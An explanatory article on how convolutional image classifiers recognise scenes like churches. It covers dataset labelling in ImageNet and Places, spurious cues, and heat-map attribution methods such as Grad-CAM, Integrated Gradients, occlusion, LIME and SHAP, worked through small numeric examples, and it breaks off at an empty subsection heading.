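# How image classifiers recognise scenes such as churches: what is known and unknown about the features they use

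## How a convolutional network turns a photograph into the label "church"

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "church", "castle" or "golden retriever". For most of the 2010s the standard design was the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers in which small filters slide over the picture and pass their results to the next layer. Engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect, but a training process sets the filters using a large collection of labelled photographs, so no one specifies what a church looks like. The finished network may label churches reliably even though its makers cannot tell whether it relied on the steeple, the stonework or the sky.

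The layered design of convolutional networks comes partly from biology. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, trace it to studies of the mammalian visual system, where cells at an early stage act much like edge filters and cells at later stages respond to more specific patterns and are less sensitive to their position. Kunihiko Fukushima built a computer model with a similar structure in 1980, and by 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues had convolutional networks that learned their filters through training.

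According to Yuille and Kersten, transformers have increasingly replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids of the two. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. In image classification, though, the difference in accuracy is small. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 625 classes of ImageNet, the field's best-known photo collection. The transformer EVA-02 agreed with the original labels on 90.1% of images and the convolutional EfficientNet-L2 on 88.2%. SigLIP 2, a vision-language model that matches pictures to written class names, reached 84.1%, and the chatbot model GPT-4o 76.4%. That GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, so its figure is a poor guide to current chatbots. The models also differ in training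 data, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of their designs.

### From pixels to feature maps

A colour photograph of a village church might show a dark stone steeple and a stone nave under a pale sky, with some trees to one side. The network's only input is the photograph's pixel values. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers.

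Its first operation is convolution. A simple filter might have three rows and three columns, with the weight 1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right. The network places the filter over a patch of nine pixels, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Real filters cover all three colours, but this example uses only brightness. Over plain sky, with a brightness of 0.9 everywhere, the sum is 0. At the left edge of the steeple, where the patch covers two columns of sky and one of stone with a brightness of 0.2, the sum is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.1. At the right edge, where the stone is on the left and the sky on the right, the sum is −2.1.

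The network repeats this at every position and writes the results into a grid. The learned filter is a unit, and the grid is that unit's feature map. For the filter above, the map has a line of high values down one side of the steeple. Engineers used to design edge filters like this by hand, but a convolutional network learns its weights in training. Because the network applies the same weights everywhere in the picture, a sliding 5 by 5 filter needs only 25 weights, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 100 by 100 grey image needs 10,000.

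The network then applies rectification, which replaces every negative value with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The 2.1 on the left flank stays and the −2.1 on the right flank becomes 0, so the network needs a second filter with the signs reversed to detect both flanks. Without rectification, a hundred convolutional layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

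Pooling then shrinks the maps. In max pooling with 2 by 2 blocks, the network keeps only the largest of the four values in each block, which halves the map's height and width. If a steeple edge shifts by one pixel, the pooled value will often stay the same.

The next convolution combines all the pooled maps. A second-layer unit might put positive weights on left-leaning edges and on right-leaning edges just beside them, so that it gives high values wherever two slopes meet in a point, as at a gable or a spire. It might just as easily learn to respond to a pattern that has no name in English.

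A unit's value depends on a region of the photograph called its receptive field, which grows with each layer. A 3 by 3 filter in the first layer covers a region 3 pixels across. After one round of 2 by 2 pooling, a 3 by 3 filter in the second layer covers 8 pixels across, and after another round, a third-layer filter covers 18. In networks with dozens of layers, a late unit's receptive field often covers most of the image. A high value at the steeple's position in a late feature map may therefore depend partly on the trees or the sky. This makes heat maps, which mark the regions said to have contributed to a label, harder to interpret.

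### The last layer, with two feature maps

At the end the network has to turn its final feature maps into a verdict. Many networks first average each map, so that a whole grid becomes one number. In GoogLeNet, one of the designs that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*, trained to name scenes, the last layer receives 1,024 such averages. (AlexNet and VGG, two other well-known designs, use layers that connect every value to every other instead.)

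Two averages are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the last feature maps are these:

```
"tower"      "stone wall"
 4  0          1  1
 0  0          2  2
```

The names are invented for the example. Units in a real network have no names, and finding out what one responds to takes a separate investigation.

The "tower" unit has a strong value in one corner and nothing elsewhere, so its average is 1. The "stone wall" unit has modest values all over, and its average is 1.5. Each possible label has one weight per map. Let "church" have the weights 2 for tower and 0.5 for stone wall, and let "monastery" have 1 and 1. The class score, also called a logit, is the weighted sum:

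- church: 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.75
- monastery: 1 × 1 + 1 × 1.5 = 2.5

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Here e^2.75 is 15.64 and e^2.5 is 12.18, which add up to 27.82. With only these two labels, the probability of church is 15.64 / 27.82, or about 56%, and that of monastery is about 44%, so the network outputs "church".

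Averaging discards position. Moving the 4 from the top left of the tower map to the bottom right would leave the average unchanged, even if that put the tower underneath the church. Averaging also favours features that cover a large area. A weak response across the whole picture can outweigh a strong one in a single spot, unless the weights compensate.

Setting a unit's map to zero in the small network removes the feature that unit detects. This is a form of ablation, which means switching off part of a network or removing part of an image to see what changes.

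| | Church score | Monastery score | Probability of "church" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maps intact | 2.75 | 2.5 | 56% |
| "Tower" set to zero | 0.75 | 1.5 | 32% |
| "Stone wall" set to zero | 2 | 1 | 73% |

Without the tower, the label changes to "monastery". In the last row, removing the stone wall lowers the church score from 2.75 to 2 but raises the church probability, because the monastery score falls further. Stonework therefore counts towards "church" if measured by the score, but against it if measured by the probability. Studies differ in which of the two they report, so comparing them requires checking which one each used.

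### Training

The weights start as random numbers, so the first labels are guesses. For each training photograph, the network computes its probabilities and a loss function measures how bad they are. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the example photograph is labelled "church", the network's probability of 56% gives a loss of −ln 0.56, or about 0.58. A probability of 99% would give a loss of about 0.01. The training program then calculates, layer by layer from the last to the first, how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The labels improve as the program repeats this over many passes through more than a million photographs.

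In one such step for the two-map network, each church weight in the last layer rises by the step size times the shortfall in probability (1 − 0.56 = 0.44) times the average of its map. With a step size of 0.1, the tower weight goes from 2 to 2.044 and the stone-wall weight from 0.5 to 0.566. The monastery weights fall by the same amounts, and the church probability rises from 56% to 63%. The stone-wall weight rises more than the tower weight only because its map has a higher average, since the calculation has no term for whether a feature belongs to a church.

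Monasteries also have stone walls, so every picture labelled "monastery" lowers the church weight for stonework again. After a million pictures, the weights reflect whichever features separated the labels in that collection. If trees stood beside churches more often than beside monasteries, a unit that responds to trees can end up with a positive weight for "church", because that weight reduces the training error.

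Yuille and Kersten make the same point using decision theory. Training minimises the average loss over the sample, and the best rule depends only on how probable each label is given the image. If trees help predict the label, a rule that ignored them would be less accurate on that sample, unless other features carried the same information.

### Where the label "church" comes from

What a network can learn about churches depends on which photographs people labelled "church". Most of the labels in this field come from two collections.

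ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms. The ImageNet class list gives the relevant set as "church, church building". The full database held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in August 2014, but *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that "a model trained on ImageNet" usually means one trained on the smaller 2012 benchmark. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that this benchmark has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 training, 50 validation and 100 test images per class. A network trained on it has therefore had at most 1,300 training pictures labelled "church".

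The organisers collected candidate images by sending each class's WordNet synonyms to several image search engines, with extra queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then saw batches of pictures with the class's definition and a Wikipedia link, and marked the pictures that contained an example of the class. The organisers kept an image if a convincing majority agreed, with a threshold that varied by class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the label was in place before any person looked at the picture. Workers could only accept or reject it. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) adds that they were not offered alternatives.

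For churches that matters, because the list is full of neighbours. Besides "church" it has "bell cote", "monastery", "mosque", "castle", "dome" and "stupa", and also "stone wall". The organisers made sure that no class is a subtype of another, but they did not rule out that one is a part of another. A bell cote is the small housing for bells on a roof or gable, and churches are where one expects to find it. A worker who saw a chapel with a bell cote under the heading "church" would say yes, and so would a worker who saw the same chapel under the heading "bell cote". A real part of a church can in this way become evidence for a rival label. (How often networks mix up church with its neighbours is a matter for the later section on explanations by named parts.)

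Russakovsky and colleagues checked the labels of 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, which is 99.7% precision. The 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues found many more problems. Their annotators went through 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, mostly leaving out animals that only experts can tell apart, and recorded every ImageNet class they saw. About 38% of the images needed more than one label. In about 14%, by the paper's counts, the original label was not among the new ones. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different images and instructions. Part of the gap is probably due to the question, since annotators more readily say that an image shows a church when asked "Is there a church here?" than when asked "Which of these thousand things are here?"

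The other collection, Places, has classes for scenes. Zhou and colleagues took the list of classes from an earlier scene database called SUN, whose makers had searched WordNet for words that complete a phrase like "I am in a place". The list separates environments that share a name, and the paper's example is the inside and outside views of churches. A photograph of pews and an altar therefore falls into a different class from a photograph of a steeple against the sky, whereas ImageNet has a single class for the building. The standard version, Places365, has 365 classes and 1,803,460 training images. Each class has between 3,068 and 5,000 training images, 50 validation images and 900 test images.

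The labelling took four rounds. The team combined each scene name with 696 common adjectives ("messy", "sunny", "desolate") and found about 60 million candidate pictures. Mechanical Turk workers judged them one scene at a time, with "no" as the preset answer, and the team discarded the work of anyone who scored under 90% on control images. Workers then checked the accepted pictures again, with "yes" as the preset answer, and rejected a quarter of them. For the third round, the team trained AlexNet on the labels so far and used it to rank the remaining 53 million pictures. In categories that were short of examples, people reviewed the pictures to which AlexNet gave a confidence above 0.8. In the last round, workers chose between easily confused pairs, such as canyon and mountain. Because the team used a network with an accuracy of 32% to select the additional pictures for review in the third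 round, the categories it added to may lean towards features the network already responded to. The paper does not report whether the church classes were among them.

Scene labels are also harder to get right. The best of the Places365 networks in the paper ranked the correct label first for about 55% of test images (top-1 accuracy) and among its top five for about 85%. Zhou and colleagues argue that top-1 accuracy is ill-defined for many scenes because several labels can fit the same place.

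### In the picture, in the activations, in the score

A feature is a property of the image that a network could respond to, such as an edge, a stone surface, a steeple or a patch of sky. The statement that a network recognises a church "by its steeple" could be any of three different claims about features, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim about a feature is that it is in the image, which anyone can confirm by looking. A photograph may show a steeple and be labelled "church" without the steeple being the reason for the label, since the same photograph also shows other things, such as sky.

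A stronger claim is that the feature can be read from the network's activations, the values that its units produce. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet that had learned ImageNet's object-centred classes and trained a simple linear classifier to name 205 kinds of scene from the values of a late layer. The classifier was right 40.8% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for random guessing and 50.0% for an AlexNet trained directly on the scenes. The layer's values therefore contained a good deal of information about scenes, but this test cannot show whether any of it affected the original network's own class scores. If the worked example had a third map that marked every tree perfectly but had a weight of 0 for both labels, a researcher could read the trees off that map without error, yet deleting it would not change either score.

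A network uses a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes the class score. In the two-map network, "church" uses both tower and stone wall, as the table above shows. Holding the rest fixed is hard with real photographs. If a steeple is cut out, something has to fill the hole, and the filling is itself a feature. A feature may also affect the score of one church photograph but not another, because a unit whose sum is far below zero outputs 0 both before and after a small change.

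Some of the features a network uses are core features, which are part of the thing the label names, as a steeple is part of a church. Others are spurious cues, which often appear with the labelled thing but are not part of it, such as trees beside a church. This distinction depends on what the word "church" means, so measuring the network cannot reveal it. The distinction is also not always sharp. A graveyard is not part of a church building, but someone who thinks of the outdoor church scene in Places as a kind of environment might well count it as a core feature.

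### Why high accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose that 48 of the 50 church photographs in a test set show a steeple with trees next to it, that the other two show neither, and that no photograph of any other class shows either. A network that responds only to steeples and one that responds only to trees would both label the same 48 correctly and miss the same two, so their accuracy would be identical. We could tell them apart only by testing them on a photograph of a steeple without trees, or of trees without a steeple. More photographs from the same source would not help if they all showed the same pairing.

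Kisel and colleagues found in 2024 that 34 of ImageNet's 50 validation images for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set. A network could score 68% on that class by recognising only that building.

*MAPS* (2026), which introduces a set of synthetic 3D scenes for probing vision models, lists ImageNet accuracies for convolutional networks ranging from 56.5% for AlexNet to 84.1% for the much newer ConvNeXt-Base. The newer network is better at predicting ImageNet's labels, but these accuracies do not show which features either network uses.

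Studying a network's mistakes gives limited evidence about the features it uses. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, sorted the errors of 962 models by likely cause. They attributed an error to spurious correlation when a model predicted a class that often appears with the true one but was not in the picture. Such errors were much more common for human-made things, which would include churches, than for animals and plants. But the method examines only wrong answers, so it misses cases where a network labels a church correctly because of the trees around it.

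Computer vision models are usually tested on images from the same source as their training images, so the test images share the training images' coincidences. Yuille and Kersten contrast this with vision scientists, who test a theory on several controlled sources, for instance one set of images that emphasises texture and another that reduces texture and emphasises shape. For a church, that could mean keeping the outline of the steeple, replacing the stone, and measuring how the class score changes.

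## Heat maps: which parts of a photograph are said to count

A heat map marks how much each region of a photograph supposedly contributed to a class score. In a heat map of a church photograph, the steeple might be bright and the trees dark. To produce the map, an attribution method divides the score among pixels or regions. Researchers have proposed many such methods, which measure different quantities, so two maps of the same photograph can disagree even if both were calculated correctly. This section explains what the numbers in the maps mean, and the next discusses whether the maps are right.

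### Class activation maps

The two-map network of the previous section averaged its "tower" and "stone wall" maps before it applied the church weights, 2 and 0.5. The order of these steps makes no difference. One can multiply every cell of the tower map by 2 and every cell of the stone-wall map by 0.5, add the two grids cell by cell, and average only at the end. The church score is still 2.75. The grid that exists just before the averaging is the class activation map. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, define it as

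```
M_c(x, y) = sum over units k of  w_k,c × f_k(x, y)
```

where f_k(x, y) is the value of unit k at position (x, y) and w_k,c is the weight from that unit to class c. (Their class score is the sum of the cells, not the average, which changes every number by the same factor.) For the example, the formula gives these grids:

```
church          monastery       church minus monastery
 8.5  0.5        5  1             3.5  -0.5
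 1    1          2  2            -1    -1
```

The church map averages 2.75 and the monastery map 2.5, which are the two class scores. The top-left cell holds 8.5 of the church map's total of 11, so 77% of the score comes from the corner with the tower. For this last step of the network, each cell shows exactly how much its position added to the score.

Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph turns it into a heat map. Zhou and colleagues used grids of 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 cells, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of the finer grid is 16 pixels wide. The heat map puts each cell's colour at that cell's position, although the unit's receptive field is usually much larger than the cell.

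The method works only for networks that average their last feature maps and then apply a single layer of weights. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to remove layers from well-known networks and retrain them, so their maps describe the modified networks rather than the originals. The changes reduced accuracy somewhat, raising GoogLeNet's top-1 error on ImageNet from 31.9% to 35.0% and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%.

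Two of the paper's examples are photographs of buildings. In one, of a bell cote, the map highlights the bell. For the other, labelled "dome", the paper shows a separate map for each of the network's top five guesses. The map for "dome" highlights the round upper part of the building, while the map for "palace" highlights the flat part below.

### Why church, and why church rather than monastery

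In the worked example, every cell of the church map is positive, which suggests that the whole building counts towards "church". In the difference map, however, the corner with the tower favours church by 3.5, and the other three cells favour monastery. The stone wall adds to the church score, but adds twice as much to the monastery score.

"Why church?" and "why church rather than monastery?" therefore have different answers. The tower and the wall both raise the church score, but the wall raises the monastery score more, so only the tower helps church beat monastery. The second question is closer to what people usually mean when they ask why a photograph was labelled "church", because the network outputs the label with the highest score. However, the answer may depend on which rival label is chosen. The same wall might favour church over "castle", for example.

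*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) draws this distinction in general terms, as "Why P?" against "Why P, rather than Q?", and produces heat maps for the second question. *CASE* (2025) tests how much the two answers differ by making maps of one image for several labels and counting how many of the most important positions they share. In the two-map network, the top-left cell is the most important for both labels, so a reader who looked only at the brightest spot could not tell the church map from the monastery map. To correct for this, *CASE* subtracts from a label's map whatever it shares with the maps for classes that the network often confuses with that label. ImageNet's labels include "church", "monastery" and "bell cote", and the ordinary maps for these may well have a lot in common.

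### Gradients

A class activation map goes back only as far as the last feature maps. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, went back to the pixels. Applied to the pixels instead of the weights, the backward calculation used in training gives the gradient of the class score with respect to the image: for each pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Near the given photograph, the score S then behaves approximately like a simple weighted sum,

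```
S(I) ≈ w · I + b,   where w is the gradient of S at the photograph
```

Each pixel has three entries in w, one per colour. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the entries' signs and used the largest as the pixel's value in the heat map. The map shows which pixels would affect the score most if changed slightly. Because it leaves out the signs, it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the church score.

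How sensitive the score is to a cell can differ from how much that cell contributes to it. In the two-map network, raising any cell of the tower map by 1 raises the tower average by 0.25 and the church score by 0.5. The gradient is therefore 0.5 in all four cells, including the three with no tower, so it does not show where the tower is. Multiplying each cell's gradient by its value gives its contribution, which is 2 in the tower's corner and 0 elsewhere.

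Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, builds on this multiplication. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted class activation maps for networks that do not end in an average, without changing or retraining them. They compute the gradient of the class score for every cell of every feature map in a chosen layer, and average the gradients over each map to get one weight per map. Then they add up the weighted maps and replace negative totals with 0:

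```
a_k = average over cells (i, j) of  ∂S_c / ∂A_k(i, j)
L_c = max(0, sum over k of  a_k × A_k)
```

Here A_k is the feature map of unit k. For the church score, the weights are 0.5 for tower and 0.125 for stone wall, and the result is the class activation map divided by 4. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree, up to a constant factor like this one, in networks that end in an average. In other designs, the gradients can differ from cell to cell, so averaging them is an approximation.

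Replacing negative totals with 0 removes evidence against the label. If Grad-CAM were applied to the difference between the church and monastery scores, the map would show a single bright cell at the tower and no sign that the wall was evidence for monastery. Selvaraju and colleagues defend the step by arguing that negative regions probably belong to other classes. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, omitting the step raised the error rate from about 60% to 75%. That is a good reason to keep it for finding the church in the picture, but not for learning what counted against "church". For that purpose, they offer a variant that reverses the signs of the gradients to highlight regions whose removal would make the network more confident of the label.

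The user also has to choose a layer. For the label "tiger cat", Selvaraju and colleagues made maps of the same photograph at different depths of VGG-16 and AlexNet. In each network, maps from the deepest convolutional layers fitted the cat best, and the fit became steadily worse towards the shallow layers.

### When the gradient is zero

Gradients have a blind spot, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a network that has a single input:

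```
f(x) = 1 - max(0, 1 - x)
```

Suppose a classifier's score for "church" depends only on x, a measure of how clearly a steeple shows. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. A photograph with x = 2 scores 1, and without the steeple it would score 0. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, because a slightly clearer steeple would not change the score. A gradient map would therefore leave the steeple dark, even though the score depends on it.

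The paper's solution is Integrated Gradients. The user first picks a baseline image, a reference picture that stands for the absence of any object and is often plain black. A program then blends the baseline gradually into the photograph, computes the gradient at each stage of the blend, averages these gradients for each pixel, and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and in the baseline:

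```
IG_i = (x_i - b_i) × average, as t goes from 0 to 1, of  ∂F/∂x_i  at  b + t(x - b)
```

where x is the photograph and b the baseline. In the example, x goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplied by the difference of 2, this gives the steeple an attribution of 1, the whole of the score.

In an Integrated Gradients map, the values for all pixels add up to the difference between the network's output for the photograph and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 stages are usually enough to bring the total within 5% of this difference, and they advise users to check the sum.

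Completeness alone does not determine how the total is divided, because there are many ways to get from a black image to a photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues use axioms to argue for the straight blend, for instance that two inputs with the same role and the same values should receive equal shares. Some of their claims that only this method satisfies certain axioms were too strong. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples, and it supplies four corrected sets of axioms.

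The axioms also allow disagreement about what a fair share is. For example, a network's score might be the smaller of two inputs, a steeple with strength 1 and stonework with strength 3. The score is then 1, and Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero assigns all of it to the steeple, because the steeple is the smaller input at every stage of the blend. Another method is to switch the two features on one at a time, in both possible orders, and average the results. Whichever feature comes second gets the whole score, so each ends up with half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result "seems somewhat subjective".

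### How the baseline changes the map

The edge filter from the previous section shows how much Integrated Gradients can depend on the baseline. The filter subtracts the three brightness values under its right column from the three under its left. At the left flank of the steeple, with sky at 0.9 and stone at 0.2, its output was 2.1. Because the filter is a weighted sum, its gradients are constant, and Integrated Gradients scores each pixel as its weight times the difference between its brightness and the baseline's. The filter outputs 0 for both a black baseline, with brightness 0 everywhere, and a white one, with brightness 1 everywhere.

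| Baseline | Share of the sky | Share of the steeple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 |
| White | −0.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

With the black baseline, the sky accounts for the output and the steeple counts against it. The white baseline reverses this. Both rows satisfy completeness and describe the same filter on the same nine pixels.

The best-documented case of this involves black pixels. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) applied Integrated Gradients with a black baseline to Inception v4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and the maps failed to highlight black parts of the objects. This would happen with any network, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which is zero for a black pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black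 camera, whose pixels can't receive any attribution. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for skin-cancer images because it would give dark lesions an importance of about zero. A church steeple that appears as a black silhouette against an evening sky would also be missing from the map.

Other baselines also have drawbacks. A white one hides white walls, and a blurred copy of the photograph keeps its colours, so the map mostly shows the effect of detail. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons, one of which tried black, blurred and noisy images, among others, and found none of them optimal. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how the baseline affects map quality, using 500 ImageNet images and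 the convolutional network ResNet18. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy on DiffID, a measure of map quality where higher is better. The paper promotes its own variant, whose scores varied less, but the gap for the standard method is large.

One remedy is to average over many baselines. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, calls this the natural solution, and the 2019 study of black pixels did it by drawing its baselines from a dataset. No single colour then vanishes from the map, but the map still depends on which photographs serve as baselines. A church's stonework would probably score lower against pictures of monasteries than against pictures of dogs.

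The problem seems milder inside the network. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) applied Integrated Gradients to feature maps instead of pixels to measure how much named features, such as a zebra's stripes, contributed to a label. Replacing the all-zero baseline with average feature maps changed the results little, though a random-noise baseline did somewhat worse in the deepest layers. The baseline probably matters less here because a zero in a feature map means that the unit detected nothing, whereas a zero in a photograph is a colour. The study covered five pairs of feature and class, none involving a building.

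### Covering parts of the photograph

A more direct way to measure a region's contribution is to cover it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This method, called occlusion, needs no gradients and works on any classifier, but the network has to run once for every position. The resulting map shows how far the probability would fall if a given patch were grey.

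One of their photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top label became "tennis ball". Another shows a car with writing on it. The most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the writing, but covering the wheel changed the class probability most. So a unit's strong response to part of a picture is a poor guide to how much that part matters for the label.

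In the two-map network, suppose that covering a quarter of the photograph with a square sets the matching cell of both maps to 0. Covering the corner with the tower lowers the church score by 2.125, the cell's 8.5 divided by 4. Covering the bottom-left corner, which has only wall, lowers the church score from 2.75 to 2.5 but raises the probability of "church" from 56% to 62%, so it matters whether a map records scores or probabilities, as it did for ablation. Zeiler and Fergus mapped probabilities, so their maps compare each label with all the other labels. Selvaraju and colleagues also made occlusion maps, but they recorded differences in the class score.

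The size of the square matters too. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. On a church, a 10-pixel square might leave so much of the steeple visible that the score hardly changes, while a 90-pixel square could cover the steeple, the sky around it and part of the roof.

Like the choice of a baseline, the choice of what fills the square can affect the map, because the filling is itself a feature. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a version that fills the square with random pixels. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) objects that such pictures look unlike real photographs, and uses an image-generating model to fill the square with something plausible. This comes closer to testing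 how the classifier would respond if the church had no steeple, but it also makes the map depend on the generator, which might fill the gap with sky or with another steeple.

Covering the photograph with a single square can also miss features that can substitute for one another. Suppose x in the levelling-off network above is the number of church towers in view. For a church with two towers, the output is 1 if either or both are visible and 0 if neither is. Covering one tower at a time therefore doesn't change the output. Detecting such features requires covering several parts at once.

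### LIME and SHAP

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, covers random combinations of regions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, and it is also the method behind a well-known demonstration with huskies and wolves that a later section describes. LIME divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies of the picture with a random selection of superpixels greyed out. It runs the network on every copy. Then it fits a surrogate, a simple formula that predicts the network's output from the list of superpixels left visible:

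```
g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + ... + w_M z_M,   with z_i = 1 if superpixel i is visible, else 0
choose w to minimise  sum over copies of  p(z) × (f(z) - g(z))²
```

Here f(z) is the network's output for the copy, and p(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. Each w_i is the superpixel's value in the heat map, which shows how much the superpixel adds to the output, on average, in pictures similar to this one. To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of superpixels with a non-zero w_i, using a limit of 10 in their image examples. The 2019 study that used generated fillings ran LIME with 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies per photograph, out of 2^50 possible combinations of superpixels.

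The superpixels limit what LIME can find. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) stresses that the choice of segmentation algorithm is crucial, since LIME can only cover the regions the algorithm supplies. If the algorithm merges a dark steeple with a dark yew beside it, the two share one weight, and the map cannot show which mattered. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) studies segmentation for pictures of documents.

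SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, which is a way to divide the earnings of a team among its members. One adds the features in every possible order, notes how much the output changes when a given feature joins, and averages these changes:

```
s_i = sum over sets S without i of  |S|! (M - |S| - 1)! / M!  ×  [ f(S and i) - f(S) ]
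```

where M is the number of features and |S| the number in the set S. The two-map network has only two features, so there are only two orders. The probability of "church" is 50% with both maps at zero, 73.1% with the tower alone, 32.1% with the wall alone and 56.2% with both. If the tower joins first, it adds 23.1 percentage points, and if it joins second, it adds 24.1, so its Shapley value is 23.6. The wall's changes are −17.9 and −16.9, which average −17.4. Starting from 50%, the two values lead exactly to 56.2%.

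Lundberg and Lee prove that, among all methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions from features, only this one has three properties. The contributions add up to the actual output, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature's share does not fall when a change to the model increases that feature's effect or leaves it the same. The proof assumes a rule for computing the network's output when a feature is missing. In the ideal version of SHAP, this is the average output over all images that match the visible part. No one can compute that average for photographs, so users fill the gaps with something simpler, as in LIME. The theorem therefore does not solve the problem of choosing a baseline.

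Trying every combination of 50 superpixels is also impossible. Lundberg and Lee instead adapt LIME's fitting procedure, which they show produces Shapley values if one weights the copies by a particular formula and drops the limit on the number of superpixels. This version is called Kernel SHAP.

The church with two towers shows how much the methods can differ on the same network. Let x be the sum of two inputs, one for each tower. Both inputs are 1 in the photograph, and each is 0 when its tower is missing.

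| Method | Share of each tower |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Occlusion, one tower at a time | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from 0 | 0.5 |
| SHAP | 0.5 |
| LIME, all four copies weighted equally | 0.5 |
| LIME, weights of 1 for both towers, 0.5 for one, 0.1 for none | 0.2 |

The last two rows differ only in how quickly the weights shrink as the copies become less like the original. The less weight LIME gives to the copy without towers, the closer its result comes to that of occlusion. Sundararajan and colleagues make the general objection that the neighbourhood LIME samples may not extend beyond the flat part of the function. None of the six rows is wrong, because removing one tower makes no difference to this network but removing both does.

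### What a bright steeple leaves open

The methods described so far all assign numbers to locations in the image. A heat map can highlight a steeple because the network responded to its pointed outline, the texture of its stone, or the contrast between dark stone and pale sky, and the highlighted area would be roughly the same in each case. A finer map alone would not solve this problem. The edge filter, for example, responds to the difference in brightness between sky and stone, which is not a property of either, yet an attribution method has to divide the 2.1 among sky pixels and stone pixels.

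Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their map highlights the cat in a photograph, but it does not make clear why the network labelled it "tiger cat" rather than another kind. They therefore multiply the map by a finer, gradient-based one, and the combined map highlights the stripes, pointed ears and eyes. For a church, such a map might trace the edges of the steeple, but it would still be unclear whether the shape of those edges mattered or only their contrast.

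Some features have no particular location in a photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No selection of superpixels could explain that label, because the tone covers the whole image. The grey light of an overcast day might similarly affect how a model classifies photographs of churches. Sundararajan and colleagues write that their method does not address how features interact or what logic the network follows.

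## Do heat maps tell the truth? Theorems and controlled tests

A heat map that highlights the steeple in a church photograph does not guarantee that the label depends on the steeple, though people tend to read it that way. Integrated Gradients, for example, guarantees that the map's values add up to a known total, but this does not show what would happen to the label if the steeple changed. To find out how much users can infer from a map, researchers have proved theorems about attribution methods and tested the maps on networks in which they had planted the features themselves.

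### One attribution, two opposite networks

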